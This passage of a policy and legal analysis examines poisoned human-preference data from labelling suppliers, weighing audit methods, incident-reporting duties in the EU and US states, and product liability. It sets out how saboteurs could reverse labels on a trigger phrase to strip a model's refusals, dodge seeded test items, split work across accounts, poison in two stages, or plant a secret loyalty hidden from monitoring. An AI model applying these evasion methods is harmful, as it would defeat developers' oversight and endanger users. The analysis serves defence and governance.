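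$$1 - (1 - 0.005 \times 0.05)^{400} \approx 0.10.$$

To raise it to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 12,000 comparisons, nearly an eighth of the batch.

Even these figures overstate the auditor's chances, because an auditor who recognises a wrong label may not recognise it as sabotage. If honest annotators err one time in ten, the sample also contains about 40 honest mistakes, and a single reversed label would look like another of them. The auditor needs to find at least two reversals to notice that they share a phrase, and the chance that the sample contains two or more is about 59 per cent. If the auditor recognises one in 20 reversals, the chance of recognising at least two is about half a per cent.

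An auditor could truthfully report that the sample's error rate was normal for this kind of work. Improving the design of the check helps more than enlarging the sample.

### Checks that work better

In duplicate labelling, a second group of annotators, unconnected with the first, judges the same comparisons without seeing the original verdicts. Where the two disagree, a third person decides. If honest annotators err at random on one comparison in ten, two of them will disagree on 18 per cent of comparisons. On comparisons the saboteur reversed, an honest second annotator will disagree 90 per cent of the time. After any third judgements, about 95 of the 500 reversals would remain. The other 405 comparisons containing the phrase would favour the right answer, so training would push the model towards refusing when it saw the phrase.

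Labelling a tenth of the batch twice could expose the attack, though it would not repair the batch. Those 10,000 comparisons would include about 50 with the phrase, and the two groups of labellers would disagree on about 45 of them, where nine would be normal. Someone would have to sort the disagreements by the words in the prompts to notice those 45 among about 1,800 honest disagreements. Double labelling would not reveal the attack if the second group were colleagues in the same plot, or if both groups followed the same corrupted instructions.

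**Seeded test items** are comparisons with known answers that the developer hides among the real ones to see who gets them wrong. They should catch people who submit gibberish or click at random, and they would have suited the problems that *Inc.* described at Scale. They are weak against the example batch because the saboteurs reverse a label only when they see their phrase, so they can answer every ordinary test item correctly.

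Rechecking about 310 comparisons per annotator would usually expose a saboteur, but only if each account belongs to a different person. A saboteur who splits 2,000 comparisons evenly among ten accounts leaves 200 in each, too few for the test even if the auditor rechecks them all. Some contributors removed from Scale's platforms returned with a VPN, which suggests that this is a practical problem. An auditor should therefore examine how a supplier verifies identities before relying on statistics about its annotators.

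The developer can train a reward model on the batch and look for phrases that change its scores. The developer would collect phrases that recur in the prompts, add each in turn to 100 test requests, and measure how often the model still scores the safer answer higher. A drop as large as the one Rando and Tramèr found with 0.5% of the data poisoned is very unlikely to be chance, even if the developer tries thousands of phrases. The method requires the batch as well as the model, and it would miss a trigger that is worded differently each time.

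A supplier can arrange duplicate labelling and seeded items, but it usually can't test the customer's model. The developer can, but it may know nothing about the people behind the accounts. A good audit would need access to both companies.

### Audits of developers

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor could ask for evidence that a developer checked purchased data if its published safety framework includes such checks, but may have little reason to raise the subject if the framework doesn't mention suppliers. In either case, the audit is of the developer, so access to a supplier's logs or annotators would probably depend on the developer's contract.

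The EU's code of practice also calls for independent external reviews of a signatory's security measures. Those measures include checking training data for tampering, so a reviewer could reasonably ask how the check is done and point out that a random sample of 400 would find very little. This puts useful pressure on developers, but the reviews don't extend to their data suppliers or to models that the code exempts from its security commitment.

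Recital 67 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the data itself. It lets developers of high-risk systems meet the data governance requirements by using third parties that offer "certified compliance services including verification of data governance, data set integrity" and training practices. Such a third party could visit a supplier and have some comparisons judged again, but the recital does not require this or define what the certifier must check. "Integrity" is also an awkward term here, because in information security it often means that nobody has changed a file without permission, which a valid signature on the example batch would confirm.

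| Check | Who undergoes it | Is it compulsory? | Would it test a supplier's labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | large frontier developers | yes, from 2028 | only if the audit extends to purchased data |
| External reviews under the EU code | signatories with the most capable models | for signatories | no, but it could test the developer's own check |
| Certified services under Recital 67 | developers of high-risk systems | no | possibly, if the developer asks for it |
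| SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | any company that pays for it, including a supplier | only if a customer insists | no |

Proposals for stronger audits have mostly focused on developers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify leading companies' safety and security claims, with secure access to unpublished information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from short audits with limited access to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. An audit of a supplier would need some of that resistance to deception, because the managers who show the auditor around might have planted the poisoned records themselves.

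Regulators would first have to know which suppliers to visit. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents, mentioning about 9,700 organisations, to find links between AI companies. They list Scale and Mercor as data providers but warn that public documents leave out private deals. Small subcontractors that don't issue press releases are the most likely to be missed.

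The food industry offers a model for tracing a chain like this. Sheh and Geappen describe how a food manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of each ingredient, its suppliers do the same for theirs, and independent bodies certify claims such as "nut-free facility". An equivalent certificate for alignment data might state that no one can both write a prompt and judge its answers, or that unconnected annotators have rejudged a tenth of every batch. A customer could use those statements without knowing how to audit a dataset. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can test food for nuts, while even experts disagree about which of two answers is better.

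### Cost and confidentiality

Suppliers can fairly object that the better checks are expensive. Mercor pays contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子, which leaves a gross margin of about 33 per cent. Labelling everything a second time at the same rates would cost about $67 on a $100 contract, twice the gross profit. Labelling a tenth of the data twice would cost about $6.70, a fifth of the gross profit. Customers would have to pay more or accept less data. The smaller cost seems easy to justify for comparisons that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but harder to justify for every set of comparisons about tone.

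An auditor could do much of the other work once and share the findings with all of a supplier's customers. This work includes examining how the supplier verifies identities, assigns tasks and controls who can edit instructions. Sharing findings makes particular sense at Mercor because, according to Foody, AI labs and ordinary businesses draw on the same network of experts. He expects more businesses to adapt open models with Mercor's data, and most of them could not afford to audit Mercor themselves.

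Confidentiality is the stronger objection. A proper audit of a supplier would expose prompts, instructions and judgements from competing companies, the same secrets that clients feared the Mercor hackers had taken. An auditor who kept copies would be a valuable target for another attack. This is a reason to examine the data on the supplier's own systems, take no copies, and tell each customer only about its own batches and about faults that affect everyone. The people who judge comparisons a second time could see the prompts without the customer's name. These measures would not remove the risk, but suppliers already show the same material to thousands of contractors, so they cannot plausibly cite confidentiality as a reason to refuse a few supervised auditors.

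If a supplier chooses its own auditor, it can shop around for a lenient one, and auditors who want repeat business know that. This arrangement is ordinary in security certification. Delve, for example, let its customers use an auditor from its network or bring their own. Mercor gets 91 per cent of its revenue from model makers, so it could hardly refuse if several of its largest customers each required an auditor that it had not picked. That auditor should draw the sample from the files the customers received, because a supplier asked to provide a sample could leave out the poisoned comparisons.

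## Who must be told about a poisoned dataset

A developer that finds the 500 reversals in the example batch before releasing a model can usually delete them without telling anyone. The EU's AI rules and the new laws in California, New York and Illinois require incident reports mainly when a model has already hurt someone. A few other duties can begin earlier, once a model is on the market, but they would rarely result in a warning to the supplier's other customers.

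The discovery could come at three points. A reviewer might notice the phrase while the model is still in training. A researcher might find it months after release, when no harm is known. Or the police might find that someone typed the phrase into a chatbot, received instructions for a weapon and used it to seriously injure one person.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental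 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The draft guidance counts unexpected system behaviour as a malfunction, so a backdoor is one. But it is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the four results. Article 73 has no equivalent of the OECD's separate term "AI hazard", which covers events that are only potentially harmful.

The Act requires developers to report a "widespread infringement" within two days, but under the draft guidance this applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident. Without that guidance, the duty would seem to cover harm that has not happened yet, because the Act's definition includes unlawful acts "likely to harm" people's collective interests in several EU countries.

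The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, sets the other deadlines. A developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system and notices a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance.

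In the recruitment version of the attack, the victim is an applicant who lost a job to someone who knew the phrase. This might never count as a serious incident, because the draft guidance would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Its recruitment example is a system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender, whereas a phrase known to a few people helps a handful of applicants, who could belong to any group.

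Under Article 73, a developer investigating an incident must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance gives overwriting training datasets as an example of such a change, so the developer should keep a copy of the poisoned batch. Article 73 does not stop a developer from deleting the 500 comparisons before an incident has occurred.

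Article 20 of the Act can require a warning sooner. If a developer learns that a high-risk system already on the market presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. If it has reason to think the system breaches the Act, it must also correct the problem and inform the organisations that use the system. A hidden phrase that made a medical system ignore symptoms would clearly create such a risk. Rigged hiring is a harder case, but the developer would probably still have to tell employers, because the system would no longer meet the Act's security requirements.

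These duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

### The code's five-day deadline

The chatbot in the police case is not a high-risk system. If its underlying model is one of the most capable, Article 55 already requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under Commitment 9 of the EU code of practice, signatories must report serious harm to someone's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days.

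Samwald and colleagues also include a five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach". The deadline applies when the involvement of the developer's model led to the breach, as it would if the model had carried out a cyberattack. It doesn't cover an intruder who breaks into a supplier and reverses labels, because that breach happens before the model is corrupted.

However, an intruder who opened the comparisons might arguably have triggered the five-day reporting deadline before any harm occurred. The code's examples of a breach include theft of a model's parameters, in which the model may be only the thing stolen. The glossary describes such theft as access to, or transfer of, the parameters "or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The deadline would apply only if the comparisons were associated assets, which stretches the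 text, since comparisons that a supplier is still preparing hardly belong to a model yet. This reading also cannot cover the annotators, who had permission to open the files.

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Finding the phrase before anyone has used it fits that definition. But the code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. Commitment 9 mentions them only as an example of supporting data that a developer adds to a serious incident report when it can reasonably connect them to the incident.

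The AI Office might still learn of a near miss indirectly. If the near miss suggests that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, the signatory must reassess its safety framework, which describes how it manages those risks. If the signatory then updates the framework, it must explain what changed and why, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A backdoor that unlocked help with weapons would probably also require an updated report on the model, because it would undermine the signatory's reasons for calling the risks acceptable. In both cases, the signatory first has to decide that an update is necessary.

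The first report after the injury must describe what the developer knows about the harm and the chain of events that led to it. The root cause analysis can come later. Developers must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final one within 60 days. The AI Office might therefore learn that a chatbot gave someone instructions for a weapon weeks before it learns that a supplier's annotators had made this possible.

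### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template, and their definitions of a "critical safety incident" are almost identical. The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

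- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

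None of these provisions mentions training data. A victim's lawyer could argue that someone who corrupts the comparisons also modifies the model's weights (its parameters) without authorisation, but the annotators never touched the stored parameters. Other parts of the laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of stored files. The narrower reading, which covers only direct changes to those files, is more likely to prevail, and even the wider one requires an injury.

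Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. An injury to one person would not normally meet this threshold.

The police case best fits "loss of control," but the laws do not define that term. A model that responds to a saboteur's secret phrase is in a sense outside its developer's control. But it is also doing what its user asked, so a regulator might reserve the term for models that act against everyone's instructions.

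A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. The example batch would not normally qualify, because the annotators, not the model, deceived the developer. A more ambitious saboteur could train a model to hide a secret loyalty from its developer's monitoring. If the developer discovered this behavior in ordinary use, it might have to report the incident even though nobody had been hurt.

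SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours and requires reports to go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, with the same "reasonable belief" standard, and requires a report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

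All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, so the developer usually has no duty to warn of danger to others until someone has been hurt.

New York's original version was broader. According to National Law Review, it listed a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident, including a failure of controls that limit the ability to modify a frontier model. A developer that discovered a group of dishonest annotators could have had trouble arguing that its administrative controls had worked. The amended Act repealed that text and adopted California's definition.

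All three laws cover only frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving other general-purpose models.

### General cybersecurity law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may offer the clearest route to an early report about software already on sale. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU, have had to report severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they must also inform affected users. An incident can count as severe even if it is only capable of weakening a product's ability to protect important data or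 functions.

A chatbot website is generally a service, but a phone or desktop app is a product, and the law can also cover the developer's servers if the app needs them to work. It is harder to tell whether the backdoor harms security in the sense the law intends. A coding assistant that runs malicious commands after a trigger clearly puts users' data at risk. A chatbot that answers one dangerous question doesn't expose anyone's data, though the developer's refusal training is arguably an important function that someone has corrupted.

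NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. The definition does not require unauthorised access, so it could cover tampering by dishonest annotators as well as by intruders. But companies must report only significant incidents, such as those that could cause severe operational disruption or considerable damage to others, and removing half a per cent of a batch disrupts very little. A covered company that did have a significant incident would have to submit an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

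In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The duty does not apply until the final rule takes effect. CISA missed its September target for finalizing the rule. It has sent the rule to the White House budget office (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

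CIRCIA's underlying definition of an incident concerns events that jeopardise information "without lawful authority". This would cover the intruder but perhaps not the annotators.

### The three discoveries compared

The table assumes that each law is in force and covers the model or company concerned.

| Rule | Before release | After release, no known harm | After one person is seriously injured |
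|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | no report | national authority, immediately, if the system presents a risk | national authority within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| EU code, most capable models | no report, except perhaps to the AI Office within 5 days of a break-in | the same, but probably also an updated model report | AI Office within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
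| California SB 53 | no report, unless the model deceives its developer | the same | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if the injury fits the definition |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | no report, unless the model deceives its developer | the same | Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, if the injury fits |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | no report, unless the model deceives its developer | the same | emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, if the injury fits |
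| Cyber Resilience Act | no report | perhaps the national response team and ENISA within 24 hours | the same |
| NIS2 | national response team or authority within 24 hours, but only for a significant incident | the same | the same |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | perhaps CISA within 72 hours of a substantial break-in | the same | the same |

### What the supplier owes its other customers

A supplier that discovers the reversals itself has no duty to report them under the AI rules, which place duties on developers and, in the AI Act, on organisations that use high-risk systems. The three states accept reports from members of the public, so a supplier or a worried annotator could send one. But the reporting forms include a question about why the event is a critical safety incident, and 500 false labels in an unused batch do not qualify as one.

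The general cyber laws don't fit the supplier much better. A dataset is not software or hardware, so selling one probably does not make the supplier a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 covers companies in listed sectors, which do not include data labelling, though a supplier that also sells cloud services could be covered. CIRCIA applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. Information technology is one of the 16, so a large supplier might be covered, depending on the final rule. It would report to CISA, not to its customers.

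NIS2 comes closest to requiring a warning. Covered companies must, where appropriate, tell recipients of their services about significant incidents likely to affect those services. If a labelling company fell under the directive, it might have to warn all its customers about an intruder who could have altered their batches.

Data protection law can also require a warning, but only about personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer without undue delay if a security breach unlawfully alters the data. If an intruder changed the assessments of real job applicants, the supplier should tell each customer whose applicants were affected. Most comparisons between two chatbot answers contain no personal data about the people in the prompts, so the duty would often not apply to the original example batch.

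For most suppliers, then, only a contract can require notice of sabotage. The clause could also cover sabotage of the supplier's work for other customers, but those customers' contracts may forbid the supplier to disclose their prompts. The parties could agree in advance on a short warning that gives only the dates, the affected accounts and the type of manipulation. After the Mercor breach, clients likewise depended largely on what Mercor chose or was obliged to tell them.

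### Voluntary reports

Developers that want to warn others already have places to do it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started an AI incident sharing scheme with a group of companies in 2024. Anyone can submit a report, and participating organisations receive anonymised information about incidents. A developer that had found the reversals could use the scheme to warn participants without announcing them publicly. Outsiders cannot see how many of the private reports, if any, concern alignment data.

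ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists poisoning of training data as a technique. Its case studies include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers directly edited an open model's parameters so that it gave a false answer. Tay resembles an attack through user feedback, but neither case involved comparisons bought from a supplier.

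The public AI Incident Database accepts reports of actual harm as well as near harm, which most laws ignore. It includes the Tay incident, but it relies heavily on news articles and other published accounts, so poisoning that a developer discovers but does not disclose will not appear there. These voluntary databases have some practical influence because the EU code requires signatories to consult incident databases when they look for serious incidents.

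CISA also takes voluntary reports, and has expanded its form to collect details based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hackers' methods. The form is better suited to describing how an intruder entered a supplier's network than how annotators with valid logins agreed to lie. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal of a US law on sharing information about cyber threats. That law gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, but it is less clear whether a trigger phrase or a list of suspect annotators would qualify.

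### Should developers report before anyone is hurt?

The case for early reporting rests on the number of customers a supplier can have. Suppose five developers buy comparisons containing the same planted phrase, and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding it independently. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, an average of one developer in five will be protected. The chance that at least one finds the phrase is

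$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67,$$

so if whoever finds it warns the others, an average of about 3.4 developers will be protected. The gain is smaller if the saboteurs use a different phrase for each customer, but a warning would still tell the others whose work to recheck.

Waiting for harm also works only if someone connects the harm to the model. A person who uses a secret phrase to obtain dangerous instructions has good reason to delete the conversation, and an employer may never learn why a weak applicant received an excellent assessment. Some poisoned models could cause harm for years without anyone reporting it.

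False alarms are a serious objection to requiring developers to report every flagged batch. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of poisoned batches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If 10 batches in 1,000 are poisoned, it will flag eight of those and about 50 clean ones. The regulator would receive mostly false reports, and honest suppliers would be harmed. Developers could also abuse the duty, since they might want to report a supplier that a competitor depends on. These problems support a duty to report only after people have examined the records and found good evidence of deliberate manipulation, such as hundreds of reversals that share a phrase and come from a few accounts.

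Attackers could also learn from an early report what the developer has noticed. Annotators who planted a trigger phrase can switch to another once they hear it has been found. If the supplier's managers planted it, they can destroy the logs. Publishing the phrase would also let anyone use it on the affected models until they are retrained, which could take weeks. These risks are good reasons to keep an early report confidential and, when the supplier is a suspect, to contact the regulator and the other customers first. They are much weaker reasons to tell nobody, because the saboteurs may realise something is wrong anyway when their accounts stop working.

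A duty to report poisoning once it is discovered might also discourage developers from looking for it, since a company that never checks its comparisons has nothing to report. The EU code's tampering check partly avoids this problem. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. A new duty would need similar protection, because otherwise the developers who check most carefully would be blamed most often.

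A duty to report confirmed sabotage confidentially within a few days seems justified even if nobody has been hurt. Confidentiality is feasible, since the three states already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. But their authorities have no duty to warn other developers. They may pass reports to other parts of government, and they must publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A developer could not learn from such a summary that its own supplier had a problem. Whoever received the early reports would need the power to ask the supplier for its customer list and a duty to contact the companies on it.

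## Who pays when poisoned data causes harm

In the EU, the victim of a poisoned model will usually have a good claim against the developer and won't have to prove that the developer was careless. It is much harder to make the data supplier or the annotators pay. The supplier's liability to the victim depends on whether a dataset counts as a component of the model, which is unsettled. The developer can sue the supplier for breach of contract, but these contracts often limit the damages.

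Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the example batch and releases it in the EU in January 2027. The trigger phrase is an ordinary remark, and a user who knows nothing about the attack happens to type it while asking about a dangerous combination of medicines. The model would have refused without the phrase, but instead it recommends doses, and the user suffers liver damage.

### The user's claim against the developer

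The claim would rest on the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU moved forward by one day in a May correction. Models already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, remain under the 1985 directive. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes serious doubts about whether that directive covers software. An update that substantially modifies an older model could bring it under the new rules.

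The new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly covers software. Its preamble includes AI systems used through the cloud but excludes most services. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to separate software from services by who mainly uses the software, judged by who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the input and checks the output. The main user of a chatbot is normally the customer, so the institute tentatively treats chatbots as products. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this question.

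The developer might object that the doses were only information. In 2021 the court refused to apply product liability to the newspaper *Krone*, which had printed harmful health advice. The institute would limit this exception to content that a system merely displays, so it would not protect the developer of a chatbot that wrote the advice itself.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The institute reads this test as allowing a court to judge software by how it behaves, without examining the code. The user therefore doesn't have to find the 500 reversals. The best evidence would be two conversations that are identical except for the phrase. If the model refuses in one and recommends dangerous doses in the other, the developer could hardly call that an ordinary imperfection.

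The user must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But a court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The AI Act can supply some of those rules, though its security requirements for high-risk systems would not cover an ordinary chatbot. A backdoor is also not an obvious malfunction, at least until someone finds the phrase that triggers it.

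Another presumption fits poisoning better. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the preamble, the user does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the model gives the same answer without the phrase and that a doctor would consider that answer safe.

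### The developer's defences

The developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. It could point to the published filters that missed most poisoned comparisons. But the preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what this developer knew, and the defence does not mention cost. A second review by unconnected annotators would probably have exposed the phrase, so the defence looks weak for the example batch. It would be stronger if data written by another model had passed on a hidden trait that reviewers could not detect by reading.

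The relevant period also lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to update it normally counts as control. If researchers publish a reliable detection method a year after release, a developer that still controls the model can no longer rely on the fact that no such method was known at launch. Countries may keep existing rules that deny this defence altogether, or deny it for particular kinds of product.

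Blaming the annotators would not help the developer. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. The same rule would help a bystander injured by an attacker who used the phrase to get weapon instructions, although it might be difficult to prove that the instructions caused the injury. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and the developer would probably argue that the user should have asked a doctor.

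The developer cannot exclude or cap this liability in its terms of service, but claims are subject to time limits. The user has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, even if the user discovers only later that a trigger phrase caused the injury. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

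### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a poisoned coding assistant wiped someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them, but a company could not claim for the loss of its customer database.

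Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim on their own either. This rules out claims over the recruitment version of the attack. The rejected applicant has suffered no injury or property damage, and the employer who hired the wrong person is normally a company, while only individuals can claim.

These victims have to rely on contracts or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given them better access to evidence and some presumptions about fault and causation. According to IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it formally did so that October. Wagner saw no urgent case for the proposal, but Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*,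 think its withdrawal leaves a significant gap because victims often cannot prove fault in a long supply chain. Poisoning supports their view, since the proof may be in the files of a supplier the victim has never heard of.

A developer that learns about the phrase and does nothing would be easier to sue. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German judgment under which Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions violated someone's rights. They expect courts to apply the same principle to generative AI.

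### Is a preference dataset a component?

The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The user can sue the supplier of the example batch for the full amount if the batch is a component, but only under national law if it is information.

The supplier would first cite the preamble, which excludes information and the content of digital files from the meaning of "product". The legislators made an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, but not for datasets. The European Law Institute concludes that data as such are not products, unless their supply is a "related service" without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's example is live traffic data for a navigation system. A batch of preference comparisons used once in training hardly counts as a related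 service, because the chatbot keeps working after its developer deletes them.

The user could answer that a component does not have to be a product. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into or connected with a product. In one situation, the preamble allows a claim against a component's manufacturer only "where the component itself is a product", a condition that would be pointless if every component were a product. The supplier could reply that the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so a company that only produces data is not a manufacturer.

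The purpose of the exclusion of information is also open to argument. Wagner finds its meaning unclear and would restrict it to pure information, such as bad medical advice in an ebook, which causes harm because a reader believes it. Preference labels cause harm by changing the model's parameters, and the chatbot's user never reads them. The labels could likewise be a raw material even though they do not remain in the finished model as separate records, just as flour is plainly a raw material of bread even though it does not remain flour.

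Treating the batch as a component fits the purpose of the directive better. Wagner argues that liability should follow control over a risk, and the supplier controls who judges the comparisons and who reviews them. A court might still favour the supplier, because the preamble expressly excludes digital files and the argument for liability takes several steps.

Even then, the user would have to show that the batch itself was defective and made the model defective. The supplier would not be liable if it proved that the developer's design or instructions caused the defect. That could happen if one of the developer's employees had slipped a corrupt rule into the labelling guide and honest annotators had followed it.

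### When another company fine-tunes the model

Suppose a company fine-tunes the poisoned model and sells it as a health app, and the app injures a user. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too.

Hacker and Holweg would judge whether a modification is substantial by the computing power it took and whether it created or increased a risk. Under their test, rewriting a model's standing instructions or doing minor fine-tuning usually doesn't count as substantial. Training on human preferences generally does, because it can change how the model weighs competing values even with little computing power.

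They then divide liability by comparing the two versions of the model. If the original produces the harmful output in a statistically significant share of tests, the original developer is liable. If only the modified version does, the company that modified it is liable. If both companies contributed, the victim can claim the full amount from either. This works well for ordinary faults, but with a backdoor the result depends on whether the testers know the trigger phrase. If they don't, the original model looks safe, and the health company may take the blame for another company's data.

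Poisoning in two stages causes a deeper problem. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning examples can seem harmless after clean preference training but take effect once the preference data is poisoned too. If the original developer had trained on such examples and the health company on reversed preference pairs, the original model would pass the comparison. Its poison would still have contributed to the harm, so a court should also ask whether the modified model would have been dangerous without it.

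The original developer may also have more control than this comparison implies. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers arguably authorises the resulting modifications, so it might remain liable for defects introduced by another company's data. The health company would probably also be liable, because it sells the app under its own name.

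The two companies would then have to settle the cost between them. Bertuzzi (2024) warns in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that small businesses may end up paying for faults in a large company's model, and that AI companies could ask their customers to waive the right to reclaim the money. The directive expressly provides for such waivers only when the maker of the software component is a small company.

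### Suing in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and its application to chatbots is still developing. According to the European Law Institute, courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. In the *K.G.M.* case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. These suits concern unsafe design and missing warnings, not sabotaged training data, so they are only a rough guide to a poisoning case.

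In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A user injured by a poisoned model would therefore have a stronger product liability claim by arguing that the backdoor was a defect than by arguing that the model gave bad medical advice.

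Many states hold manufacturers strictly liable, however careful they were, when a product has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from its intended design. A backdoor that the developer never intended seems to fit that definition. The developer would answer that every copy of the model behaves the same way, which is more typical of a design defect. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, so the developer's checks on its data would matter.

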